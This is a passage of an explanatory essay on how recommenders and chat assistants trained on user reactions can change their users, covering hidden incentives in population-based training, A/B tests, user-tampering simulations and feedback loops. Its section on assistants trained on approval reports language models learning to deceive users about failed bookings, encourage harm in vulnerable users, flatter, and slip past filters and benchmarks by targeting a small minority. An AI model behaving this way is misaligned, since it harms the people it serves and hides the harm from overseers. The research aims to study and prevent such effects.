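Defecting always earns 1/2 more than cooperating at the present step, but it lowers the reward at the next step by 1. Constant defection therefore earns −1/2 a step, and constant cooperation earns 0. Krueger and colleagues set the discount γ to 0, so only the immediate reward counts and the intended behaviour is to defect. Cooperation, despite its name, is the failure, and it corresponds to a feed that gives up a click now to make the viewer keener later.

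The learner's policy is a single number that sets p, its probability of cooperating. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning method, makes actions more or less likely according to the rewards that follow them. With γ at 0, REINFORCE alone led learners to defect, as intended. When population-based training tuned REINFORCE's step size, learners often cooperated. This required a large population (the sizes tried were 10, 100 and 1,000) and short intervals between copying steps. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and short intervals give the outer loop more opportunities to copy it.

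One cause is that an outer loop can work over a longer time scale than the inner one. To isolate this cause, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with a second copy of REINFORCE, which adjusted the learners to increase their total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation then appeared only when T was greater than 1. A total over several steps reflects how each defection lowers the reward on the next step, an effect the inner loop ignores.

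Yet population-based training produced cooperation even at T = 1, when it judged each learner on one reward. The cause here is a correlation between a learner's current policy and the state that it faces. A learner that cooperates with probability p now probably did so a step ago too, and if so, its expected reward at any single step is

p − p/2 − 1/2 = (p − 1)/2

The first p is the reward gained from having cooperated before, and p/2 is the reward lost by cooperating now. The sum rises with p, so an outer loop that compares learners on a single reward will tend to favour the cooperative ones, even though each would have received more at that step by defecting.

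In an example from Krueger and colleagues, five learners all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so the outer loop copies it over another learner. At the next step, the new defector earns 1/2 because the learner it replaced had just cooperated. The original defector now faces the consequences of its own defection and earns −1/2, the lowest reward of the five. A defector earns more than the cooperators only in its first step of defecting, so if no learner switches again, the outer loop replaces both defectors within a few steps and all five return to cooperation.

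The correlation can also mislead a learner that has no outer loop. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of each action's reward and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. In this experiment it took a random action 10 per cent of the time and, with γ at 0, estimated only immediate rewards. If each action followed defection and cooperation equally often, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and the learner would defect. But a learner that keeps cooperating mostly records the 0 in the table's bottom row, while one that keeps defecting mostly records the −1/2 in the top row. When the estimate for defecting becomes the higher one, the learner switches to defecting, collects a series of low rewards, and switches back.

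In three of the five runs the paper shows in detail, the learner kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Over a larger set of 30 runs it failed in ten, and some failures persisted when the experiment ran for 50,000 steps instead of 3,000. The failures also depended on how the learner was initialised. Krueger and colleagues gave it an artificial memory of having defected twice in a row for a reward of −1/2 and made it begin as though it had just cooperated. Without such an initialisation, it always learned to defect. The result shows that setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but we can infer little from it about how often a Q-learner would go wrong by itself.

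A recommender that estimates the value of football from average clicks could make the same mistake. If the app shows football mainly to people who saw a lot of it last week, the average is raised by enthusiasm that last week's clips created. The effect of many clips is then attributed to today's clip alone, and the app keeps choosing football over something the viewer would have been more likely to click on today.

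### A simulated news site

To see whether the same thing could happen in content recommendation, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Each type of reader has a loyalty, which determines how often they visit, and interests, which determine what they click on. At each step the simulation draws a reader, a small neural network chooses an article for the top position, and the reader clicks on something. The network learns only to predict the click.

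Two rules then change the readers. For a reader of type x who is shown an article of type ŷ,

- loyalty: gₓ becomes gₓ + α₁Wₓ,ŷ
- interest: Wₓ,ŷ becomes Wₓ,ŷ + α₂, after which the simulation rescales the reader's interests to a fixed overall size

Here g is loyalty and W is interest. The first rule makes readers come more often when the top article suits them and less often when it doesn't. The second rule always increases their interest in whatever the site puts at the top. In the main experiment α₁ was 0.03 and α₂ was 0.003, so the audience changed faster than individual tastes.

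Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without it, using matching random seeds. Each trial had 20 learners, each with its own copy of the site and all starting with the same readers. In the trials with population-based training, the outer loop compared the learners' accuracy every ten steps and replaced the worst learners with copies of the best, without altering any hyperparameters.

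With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster and further. Readers' interests also changed faster and ended further from where they began. The mix of readers changed faster too, and after a few hundred steps the audience typically consisted of a single type of reader.

More accurate learners might change readers more just because they choose more suitable articles, so Krueger and colleagues also compared learners at the same level of accuracy. Below about 60 per cent accuracy, learners with the outer loop had changed their readers less than learners without it. Above that level, they had changed their readers more, both in who visited and in what visitors liked. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong learners can take advantage of the incentive. The comparison is an imperfect control because accuracy depends partly on how far the readers have already changed.

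In the simulation, the outer loop increased how much readers changed, but only when the initial mix of readers was close to even and the audience changed faster than individual interests. Krueger and colleagues suggest that if tastes change too quickly, the learners must keep relearning the task, which leaves the outer loop little to exploit. The simulation can't show that recommenders change people, because its rules make readers change no matter what the site recommends and never let them tire of a subject.

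### Moving learners between environments

A learner benefits from changing its environment only if it is still there afterwards. Krueger and colleagues therefore tried a technique they call context swapping. With N learners and N copies of the environment, every learner moves to the next copy after each step. If N is larger than the outer loop's interval, no learner returns to a copy before the next comparison.

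In the prisoner's dilemma test, a learner that cooperates now makes the next step more rewarding for its successor. Cooperating lowers its own reward and raises a rival's score, so the outer loop becomes less likely to copy it. Context swapping reduced unwanted behaviour in both unit tests to nearly the level seen with plain training. One exception was a population of ten with T = 1, where learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. With swapping, none of the Q-learning runs produced mostly cooperative behaviour.

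The technique didn't work on the simulated news site. With population-based training, it had no noticeable effect on how fast or how far the readers changed, and without that training it mainly hampered learning. The copies of the site begin with identical readers but diverge, so the best predictions for one may be wrong for another. Krueger and colleagues consider the technique unsuitable for such an environment. This is a serious limitation, since a recommender's users are unlikely to stay interchangeable.

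### Choosing models by A/B test

Most platforms choose their models partly by A/B test, and repeated testing is much like population-based training. Engineers train several versions on logs, give each to a group of users, keep the one with the best results, and start the next round from it. This kind of selection could reveal an incentive to change users, as Krueger and colleagues' outer loop did, but that is an inference, because they ran no live tests.

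In a simple example, viewers click on 50 per cent of clips every day in a plain version of the video app, and on 46 per cent at first in a version heavy on football. Each day of football raises a viewer's later click rate by one percentage point, whichever version she then uses. The football version loses a seven-day test, averaging 49 per cent, but wins a fourteen-day test, averaging 52.5 per cent, even though engineers may have trained both versions only to predict the next click. It would also win the seven-day test, by 52 per cent to 50, if the engineers compared only the last day. As with population-based training at T = 1, a single day's click rate depends on what the same version did on earlier days.

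This result depends on viewers staying with one version, as they commonly do. For example, *Enhancing Prediction Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which describes a system that recommends further reading beneath articles, reports that each user receives recommendations from only one model throughout a test. If the video app instead swapped its two groups between versions every day, both versions would benefit from the growing taste for football, and the plain one would lead by four or five points each day. But swapping would also hide delayed benefits that users welcome, such as coming to like a subject they are glad to have found.

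Companies already do something like slow context swapping when they reassign users at random for each new test. Users who became more enthusiastic under one version are then spread evenly across the versions in the next test, so a version gains an advantage only from changes in users that improve its results before its own test ends. Longer tests, and measures such as return visits, give better evidence of lasting value to users, but on this reasoning they also give a version more time to benefit from changing its users.

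Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that a system can't learn during training to use a form of influence that takes longer than its horizon, and that influence that lowers reward at first is worthwhile only if enough time remains to make up for it. They also warn that it is often hard to tell whether a system is truly myopic. A ranker's loss function may be myopic even though the company's process of testing and replacing rankers is not. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) describes repeated retraining as a form of reinforcement learning in which the population is the state and each new set of model parameters is an action.

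A/B tests also probably select more weakly than the unit tests did. Population-based training needed many learners and frequent comparisons to produce failures, whereas a team of engineers may test a few versions over several weeks and see differences barely larger than the noise. A test on a small share of users also misses some of the changes that a full launch would cause. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) notes that users, items and the people who make them influence one another across the two versions. If a new ranker would lead video makers to produce more football, they have little reason to switch while only 5 per cent of viewers have it, so the test can't reward the ranker for that change.

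Automation is removing some of these limits. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, describe a system at YouTube in which agents built on Google's Gemini language models propose, train and test changes to the ranking model. The paper writes the task as two nested problems. In the inner one, training finds the parameters that minimise an engineered loss on logged data 𝒟, given a configuration Φ that includes the model's architecture and the definition of its reward:

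θ*(Φ) = the θ that minimises L(𝒟; θ, Φ)

In the outer one, the system looks for the configuration whose trained model does best on live business metrics M, within limits on matters such as training cost:

Φ* = the Φ that maximises M(θ*(Φ))

The logged data are fixed while the inner problem is solved, but M is measured on users who have been exposed to the model, so it includes any change the model has caused in them by then. The inner model is already a reinforcement learner, with a reward built from reactions within a session, while the outer metrics take days or weeks to observe. An agent ranks the candidates daily, sends the most promising to live experiments, and ends those that fall behind. Wang and colleagues say it runs roughly 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten when engineers do the work by hand.

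In one case the system tuned four settings of the reward using live experiments alone. Within two weeks it found values that raised a metric for the whole of YouTube by 0.05 per cent and one for the part of the service under test by 0.21 per cent. Engineers had tried and failed for several months to improve both at once. The new settings may simply serve viewers better, and gains this small don't suggest that anyone's tastes were transformed. But a system could most easily start selecting settings that change users when it tunes on live results alone, because the settings don't first have to pass a comparison on old data.

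Unlike population-based training, the YouTube system copies only configurations, not learned parameters, so it can favour a way of changing users only if that way recurs when a model is trained afresh. It also uses a language model to choose what to try next, whereas population-based training relies on random alterations. Similar systems are spreading. *RecHarness* (2026) lists several in which language-model agents write, implement and evaluate improvements to recommenders in a closed loop, and *A/B Agent* (2026) presents an agent that develops strategies through A/B tests in industry.

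At YouTube, people supply the initial research idea and review the metrics at the end. The system can also enforce guardrails, which are limits on how far a chosen metric may move. If the company tracked the number of users, a guardrail could catch a version that drove users away, but it would not catch one that made them more interested in whatever the ranker predicts best, because that change would look like success in the metrics.

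## Reinforcement learning on users' reactions, in feeds and in chat assistants

Repeated A/B tests may favour rankers that change their users, even if each ranker learns only to predict the next click. Reinforcement learning can have this effect during training, because it can teach a policy to accept fewer reactions now to get more later. Several large platforms have used reinforcement learning in their feeds, and developers use related methods to train chat assistants on people's approval of their replies.

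### A feed as a decision process

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- the state s, which is what the system has on record when it makes a choice
- the action a, which is what it chooses
- the reward, a number that measures how well things went
- the transition function T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
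- the discount γ on later rewards

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, however the system got there.

*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy used at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. The policy acts each time a user's app requests more videos. The state includes the user's age, gender and location, her recent videos and reactions, and the videos now available. The action is a set of weights between 0 and 4, one for each of eight predicted reactions, such as a like, a comment or a long view. The app scores each video by the weighted sum of these predictions, much as X does, and shows the six with the highest scores. The policy therefore can't pick a subject directly, but it can favour videos that the user is likely to comment on over videos that she is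 likely to watch for a long time.

The reward depends partly on how soon she comes back. If Dᵢ is the time between the end of session i and the start of the next, training aims to minimise

D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …

With γ at 0.95, the gap after the twenty-first session counts a little over a third as much as the gap after the first. Watch time and interactions also earn reward, because a policy learns slowly from a signal that arrives only after each session.

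The algorithm learns from logged sequences how long the later gaps tend to be after each choice of weights, so nobody has to write down the transition function. The policy moves towards weights that shorten the gaps. If the videos change a user's habits, the gaps reflect that change too, whether or not she welcomes it.

In a live test, Kuaishou compared the policy with a standard automated search for good weights. After about 100 days, users with the new policy opened the app 0.45 per cent more often, and there were 0.2 per cent more daily users. Next-day retention rose by 0.053 per cent and seven-day retention by 0.063 per cent. The gains built up slowly for 80 days and then rose sharply. Cai and colleagues take this growth as a sign that the training worked, but users gradually forming a habit could produce a similar curve.

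They also tested the method in a simulator built from logs of short-video viewing. When a basic version counted only the next gap between visits, simulated users returned after an average of 2.001 days. Giving weight to later gaps as well shortened the average slightly, to 1.961 days.

### What other platforms have reported

In 2019 YouTube's engineers reported using REINFORCE to train one of the models that pick candidate videos. According to Rawat, the state summarised a user's watch history, the action was one video from a catalogue of millions, and the reward covered a period of 4 to 10 hours. A version that accounted for the app showing several videos at once raised watch time by 0.85 per cent over its predecessor, while the number of videos viewed fell by 0.16 per cent. Rawat notes that the engineers never isolated the effect of taking later reactions into account. The gain is therefore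 not evidence that doing so helped, let alone that the model changed anyone's tastes.

Facebook used reinforcement learning to decide whether to send or drop each notification. Fortune (2018) reported that staff rewarded the system when an alert led someone to interact with other users and penalised it when nobody responded. It learned to send alerts that prompted people to comment instead of merely clicking. Rawat says that the policy increased activity and meaningful interactions compared with the supervised system it replaced, but gives no figures. When Facebook released Horizon, its reinforcement learning platform, in 2018, it said it had also used the platform to personalise suggestions from its assistant M and improve the quality of streaming video.

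*Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) presents the platform as a tool for problems where feedback is slow and experiments need care because there is no simulator of the users. Rawat describes how engineers can use it before training to check whether any feature of the state both responds to the system's actions and helps to predict reward. If none does, they can just estimate the immediate return of each action. When the state records a user's recent behaviour, passing this check means that the system's choices affect what she does next in a way that matters for reward. The effect may be harmless (for example, she has had enough alerts for one day), but reinforcement learning has an advantage over simpler methods only where such an effect exists.

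Spotify's engineers based their approach to podcasts on an effect of this kind. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) hypothesizes that recommendations contribute to long-term satisfaction by helping people form "item-level listening habits", meaning recurring engagement with a particular podcast. The paper also says that companies almost always train recommenders on short-term metrics, because long-term outcomes are hard to measure and to trace to a single recommendation.

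By 2025 Kuaishou had extended the approach to the relationship between a user and the people whose videos she watches. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports a test on a fifth of the users of Kuaishou's short-video feed in November and December 2024. Average watch time rose by 0.131 per cent and weekly retention by 0.021 per cent. The paper attributes these gains to stronger relationships between users and video authors. That would be a change in the users, but these two figures aren't enough to confirm it.

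In 2026 engineers have been applying reinforcement learning to recommenders that generate item identifiers the way a language model generates words. One method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), was already used to train language models. It samples several outputs for the same request, scores them with a reward model, and makes the ones that beat the group's average more likely. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports two production tests. Using plain GRPO to raise the reward model's scores produced no significant gain in engagement, while a version that limited the training to more reliable cases raised dwell time by 0.23 per cent.

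A system that uses reinforcement learning may not look far ahead. GRPO, for example, compares alternatives for one request, so it accounts for later reactions only if the reward includes them. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes a Kuaishou system that was trained without reinforcement learning and uses predicted clicks to guide its choices when serving recommendations. In a two-week test, it raised live-streaming watch time by 0.689 per cent, a larger relative gain than Kuaishou reported in watch time or visits for its long-horizon policies.

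*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) trains a policy on the discounted reward of a whole session. Its evidence that this improves long-term value comes from the logs of an older policy, which earned a return of 0.59. Three ways of estimating the new policy's return from those logs gave 1.47, 0.54 and 0.63. The second estimate is lower than the old policy's return, which shows how uncertain such comparisons are without a live test.

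### Alice, Bob and the hidden variable

A policy of this kind could learn to change people because they yield more reward once they have changed. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2023, with work dating from 2021), Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering and explain where in the decision process the incentive comes from.

In one example, two students, Alice and Bob, have just joined a media platform. It has shown both the same three articles about student politics, and both have clicked on all three. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system may have identical records of the two, in which case it would make the same predictions for both. But if it shows them an article on federal politics, Alice is more likely than Bob to click.

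The recorded state therefore doesn't fully determine how likely a user is to react. Kasirzadeh and Evans add a hidden variable, θ, for the unrecorded interests and opinions that affect her reactions. In their model, recommendations can also change θ, since what people read may alter their interests.

They represent the problem with a causal influence diagram, a graph in which arrows show what affects what. Squares stand for the system's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. If A is a recommendation, S the recorded state and R the reward, the diagram includes these two paths:

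- A₁ → S₂ → R₁
- A₁ → θ₂ → S₃ → R₂

The designers want the upper path, in which the platform shows Alice an article, she clicks, and the system earns a reward. In the lower path, the article changes Alice's interests, which makes her more likely to click on a later article, and that click earns the reward.

Everitt and colleagues define a system as having an instrumental control incentive on a variable if the variable lies on a path in the diagram from one of the system's decisions to one of its rewards. θ lies on such a path, so the system has this incentive on θ. This means only that influencing θ could affect the reward. The system has what Kasirzadeh and Evans call an instrumental goal only if some achievable change in θ would also raise the expected reward.

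They then give two definitions of user tampering:

- User tampering is *learnable* for a recommender if it has an instrumental goal to affect θ at some point in time.
- A recommender *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one state, its policy makes a different recommendation from the one that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences.

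Learnability corresponds roughly to what Krueger and colleagues call a present incentive, which a system may never learn to act on.

The definition of exploitation is clear but hard to apply, because no company can train a second policy on people whom recommendations don't affect. It is also so broad that a policy can meet it without harming anyone. A policy that spaces out football clips so that a viewer won't tire of them takes account of their effect on her, and so might one that introduces her to a subject she is glad to have found. Both could count as exploiting user tampering. Kasirzadeh and Evans also use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, so a changed belief counts in the same way as a changed preference.

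### Why the reward function stays intact

A feed's reward depends on the user's reactions, but Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that changing the user doesn't change the reward function. If a click earns 1 point, it still earns 1 point after the user has become a football fan. Her new interest changes the probability that showing her football leads to a state in which she has clicked. That probability belongs to the transition function, so they classify the problem as transition tampering rather than reward tampering.

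In reward-function tampering, the system has to learn what its designers want, and it can influence what it learns. A cleaning robot, for example, might ask its owner what counts as a tidy room. If it asked leading questions, it could conclude that a dusty room is fine and then collect a high reward for doing little. The owner's real standard hasn't changed, so designers could in principle compare the robot's estimate with it. But a recommender that turns someone into a football fan changes the person's actual interests, which leaves no fixed standard for comparison.

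The distinction matters because several proposed remedies for reward tampering don't carry over. They work only if the hidden standard doesn't affect the states the system observes. In a feed, users' interests affect their clicks, which are part of the state. If designers removed the clicks, the system could no longer learn which recommendations work.

Another remedy, which does not have this requirement, is to model a user's interests at the start and reward the system for the engagement that this model predicts, whatever she does. The system would then gain nothing by changing her. But if she developed an interest in politics on her own, it would go on treating her as someone who had none. To avoid this, designers would need to know how her interests would have changed without the system's influence. Kasirzadeh and Evans consider this an open problem, despite some progress in work by Carroll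 and others.

### A simulated political feed

To test whether an algorithm would find and use this kind of influence, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a feed that recommends 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. The system earns 1 point per click. Five types of user begin with these probabilities of clicking:

| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
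|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The simulated users also change. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, the simulation multiplies her probability of clicking on left-wing posts by a random factor that averages more than 1, and caps the probability at 0.75. The same rule applies to right-wing users with the two sides swapped, and centrists don't change. The system can't observe these probabilities directly. It records only how many posts from each source it has shown and how many the user clicked on.

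Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a policy with a basic form of Q-learning, which approaches the best possible policy given enough experience. They set γ to 0.999, so a click at the end counted almost as much as one at the beginning. Then they ran the finished policy 10,000 times with each type of user.

For roughly the first quarter of the run, the policy showed left-wing users left-wing and centrist posts, which revealed their political leaning. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing posts, though they seldom clicked on them. In the second half it showed them mainly left-wing posts, which they were now more likely to click on. It did the same with right-wing users, but with left-wing and right-wing posts swapped. It could not polarise centrists, and mostly showed them what they already liked.

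Simple arithmetic shows why this can pay. Suppose the system already knows that it is dealing with a strong left-wing user. Thirty left-wing posts at a click probability of 0.4 would yield 12 expected clicks. If it instead shows 8 right-wing posts at 0.1, and these raise her probability of clicking on left-wing posts to 0.75, the remaining 22 posts bring the total to

8 × 0.1 + 22 × 0.75 = 17.3

A myopic policy wouldn't do this. Whether the opening increases total clicks also depends on the number of posts. Over 12 recommendations, the same opening would yield 3.8 clicks, compared with 4.8 for showing only left-wing posts.

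The strength of the effect also matters. To take the user from 0.4 to 0.75 in eight steps, each right-wing post has to raise her probability by about 8 per cent of its current value. If each raised it by less than about 3 per cent, showing those eight posts would lose more clicks than it gained. Kasirzadeh and Evans based the direction of the effect on research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. But they built the effect into the simulation as an assumption, so their results show that a learning algorithm can discover and use such an effect but provide no evidence that real feeds polarise people this way.

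The policy followed the same three phases with types of user that were absent from training, including one who clicked on half of left-wing posts and 5 per cent of all others. The phases also reappeared when Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained the policy several times. They compared it with a simple rule that chose sources at random for the first ten posts and then stuck to the one with the best record. The rule earned a similar reward. They find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the polarising policy, even though the rule did about as well and polarised users only by chance. The learned strategy therefore gained little over the rule, even in a simulation designed to make such a strategy possible.

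Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that the simulation is highly abstract. It has only three sources, its users don't develop new interests on their own, and it does not use deep Q-learning, which is more practical at industrial scale. A real platform would also have to distinguish the recommender's influence from many other causes of a user's behaviour, whereas one rule accounts for every change in the simulation.

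### Assistants trained on approval

The same framework applies to a chat assistant built on a large language model. The state is the conversation so far, the action is the next reply, and the reward measures how much someone approved of the reply. Developers usually pay annotators for these judgements, but users' own ratings, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, are free and plentiful, and they come from the people the company wants to satisfy.

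Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on such ratings, with other language models playing the users. They used four settings:

| Setting | Replies per conversation | The user's situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 1 | Strongly wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and likes to hear support for it | To encourage the behaviour |
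| Booking | 2 | Wants a ticket and can't see that the booking tool has failed | To claim success, or to discourage the booking |
| Advice | 2 | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks, so that the user is more likely to do it |
| Politics | 1 | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, learns from replies labeled good or bad. In each round, the current model talked to the simulated users, the researchers collected the best- and worst-rated conversations, and training on these made the model more likely to produce replies like the good ones. The next round started with the newly trained model.

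The experiments began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had trained to avoid harm. At the start it behaved almost entirely well, except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme as training went on. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Every simulated user in these runs rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, especially for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore made most of the therapy users approve of responsible advice and varied the share who approved of harmful encouragement. Even when this vulnerable group was only 2 per cent of users, the model learned to recognise them from background information in the conversation. It encouraged them to do harmful things and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

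The other 98 per cent of users don't prevent this, because the model can respond to different people differently. Suppose vulnerable users approve of 90 per cent of encouraging replies and 30 per cent of responsible ones, and the rates are reversed for everyone else. If the model gives everyone responsible replies, the overall approval rate is 88.8 per cent. If it gives everyone encouraging replies, the rate is 31.2 per cent. If it tailors its replies, the rate is 90 per cent, so a company that looked only at the average would see a small improvement.

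Williams and colleagues point out that a model has less scope to target paid annotators, because it generally has no information about the person who will rate its reply. It can exploit only weaknesses that annotators tend to share.

Mixing standard safety examples into the training data did little to prevent the harm, even when they made up as much as 75 per cent of the data. The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to cast doubt on the trip instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

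Standard tests often missed the change as well. Training on ratings that rewarded harm had little effect on the models' scores for toxicity and for sycophancy (flattering people or telling them what they want to hear). When only 2 per cent of therapy users were vulnerable, the scores were no worse than before training. Adding safety examples improved the scores but did little to reduce the harm. The tests measure how a model treats people in general, and these models behaved badly only when a conversation resembled the vulnerable cases in training.

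Williams and colleagues also had a model write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user's well-being, even when that required misreading the conversation. Written reasoning doesn't reliably reflect how a model arrives at its answer, so it can't establish that the model intended to manipulate anyone.

The main limitation is that no real people took part. The researchers accept that some of the simulated reactions are unrealistic, and their case depends on the claim that a small minority of users might react that way. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, where a model would have more opportunity to influence a user and benefit later. Training became unstable, and harm was not significantly greater than in the short conversations.

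### Pleasing a user and changing one

A user's approval can rise because a reply fits what she already wants or because it changes her, and the four settings differ in this respect. In the politics setting, the user has an opinion before the model replies, and the model gets a high rating by agreeing with it. Agreement may harden the opinion, but the model gets no later rating that could reward this. The therapy setting works the same way, though the reply there may encourage someone to do serious harm. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's terms, the reward in both settings comes by the direct path and not through a change in θ.

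The advice setting comes closer to user tampering. The user decides what to do after the model's first reply and before its second. If she tries smoking, the simulation gives her a good experience, and she then tends to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model therefore gets more reward for leading her to smoke. In the booking setting, it gets more reward by giving the user a false belief or making her less keen on the trip. All of this happens within a single short conversation, so the experiments don't show a model learning to change lasting preferences.

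In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, the company said the update had made the model try to please people by validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. One of several changes was an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

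The company's checks before release resembled those that Williams and colleagues had found inadequate. Offline evaluations looked good, and in A/B tests the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its release checks and released the model. The episode shows that a measure of approval can favour a model that pleases people too much. Because a rating records only how a person felt about a reply, the episode doesn't show whether the model changed what anyone believed or wanted.

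Later experiments with real people looked at both effects. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more often than human advisers did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, including one in which people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant. Participants who dealt with a sycophantic model became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

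In these experiments, the replies that pleased people also changed their judgement of a dispute and what they intended to do about it. Nobody had trained the models to cause this change, and the participants may have rated the replies highly for other reasons. A company that trained an assistant on such ratings would still make replies with this effect more common. The experiments measured reactions soon after a conversation, so they don't show how long the change lasts.

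In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that training on averaged judgements serves people with minority preferences badly, and proposes assistants that keep learning from each person's ratings, corrections and engagement. Such an assistant could give an expert and a beginner different explanations, which both would probably welcome. She acknowledges that personalisation could lead to psychological manipulation, but considers the risk manageable if the same safety limits apply to everyone.

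To enforce those limits, developers would have to find harmful replies that only a few people receive. Williams and colleagues recommend looking for them by closely inspecting suspicious replies to conversations like those used in training. Outside evaluators generally can't do this, because only the developer has the training conversations.

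## How repeated retraining shifts users without any plan

Unlike a long-horizon policy, a ranker trained only to predict the next click is not rewarded in training for changing users, but the clips it selects may still change what they like. When engineers retrain it, the new version fits users' current preferences and selects clips accordingly.

### One loop over six weeks

Suppose the video app shows a viewer 100 clips a week, all on football or cookery. At first she clicks on 55 per cent of the football clips and 50 per cent of the cookery clips. In week 1 the app shows 50 of each. Every week after that, engineers retrain a model that estimates her click rate for each subject from the previous week's log. The app then shows 50 football clips, plus four more for each percentage point by which her estimated click rate for football exceeds that for cookery, up to a limit of 90 football clips.

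Her taste may change as well. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, used a simple rule for this in their simulations. Let μ be her interest in a subject, which makes her probability of clicking 1/(1 + e^−μ). After each clip on that subject,

- μ becomes μ + δ if she clicked
- μ becomes μ − δ if she didn't

With δ = 0.01 and one update at the end of each week, the average results are as follows.

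| Week | Football clips shown | Her click rate on football | Football clips shown if her taste never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 55% | 50 |
| 2 | 70 | 56% | 70 |
| 3 | 75 | 58% | 70 |
| 4 | 83 | 61% | 70 |
| 5 | 90 | 66% | 70 |
| 6 | 90 | 72% | 70 |

When the system's estimate of the user's interest in football is slightly ahead, it shows her more football. She then clicks on football more often and comes to like it more, which raises the estimate further. Her interest in cookery stays the same because she clicks on half of the cookery items she is shown, so the increases and decreases cancel out.

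If her taste is fixed, the loop stops after one turn. She clicks on more football in week 2 because she sees more of it, but her click rate is still 55 per cent, so the estimate doesn't change. A cruder app that counted clicks without dividing by the number of clips shown would treat the rise from 27.5 football clicks to 38.5 as growing interest. It would show her still more football, and its estimate of her taste would drift even though her taste hadn't changed.

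### When only the record drifts

Much of the research on feedback loops concerns distortions in the recorded data. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) notes that even small distortions compound over time. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a literature review, focuses mainly on loops that skew a model's data rather than loops that change users' preferences.

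In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020), Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues started with about a million real film ratings by 6,040 users of the website MovieLens. They then simulated 20 rounds in which a recommender offered each user a list, the user picked from it, and the choice went into the training data. With all three algorithms tested, the average popularity of the recommended films rose, and the mix of genres in users' profiles moved steadily away from its starting point.

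The simulated users chose films only by their position on the list, favouring those nearer the top whatever their genre, so their profiles had to follow the recommendations. Mansoury and colleagues say that the system's representation of people's tastes shifted, not the tastes themselves. The shift was larger for women, who had supplied only a quarter of the ratings. Their profiles moved towards the original average for all users, which men's ratings dominated.

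Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, gave their simulated users real but fixed preferences. A user picks the item with the highest value of

n^(−0.8) × P

where n is the item's place on the list and P is the part of its value to her that she can judge in advance (98 per cent on average). To measure how alike two users' choices are, Chaney and colleagues divided the number of items both had chosen by the number that either had chosen. They compared the result with what the same users would have done under ideal recommendations, based on each item's true value to them.

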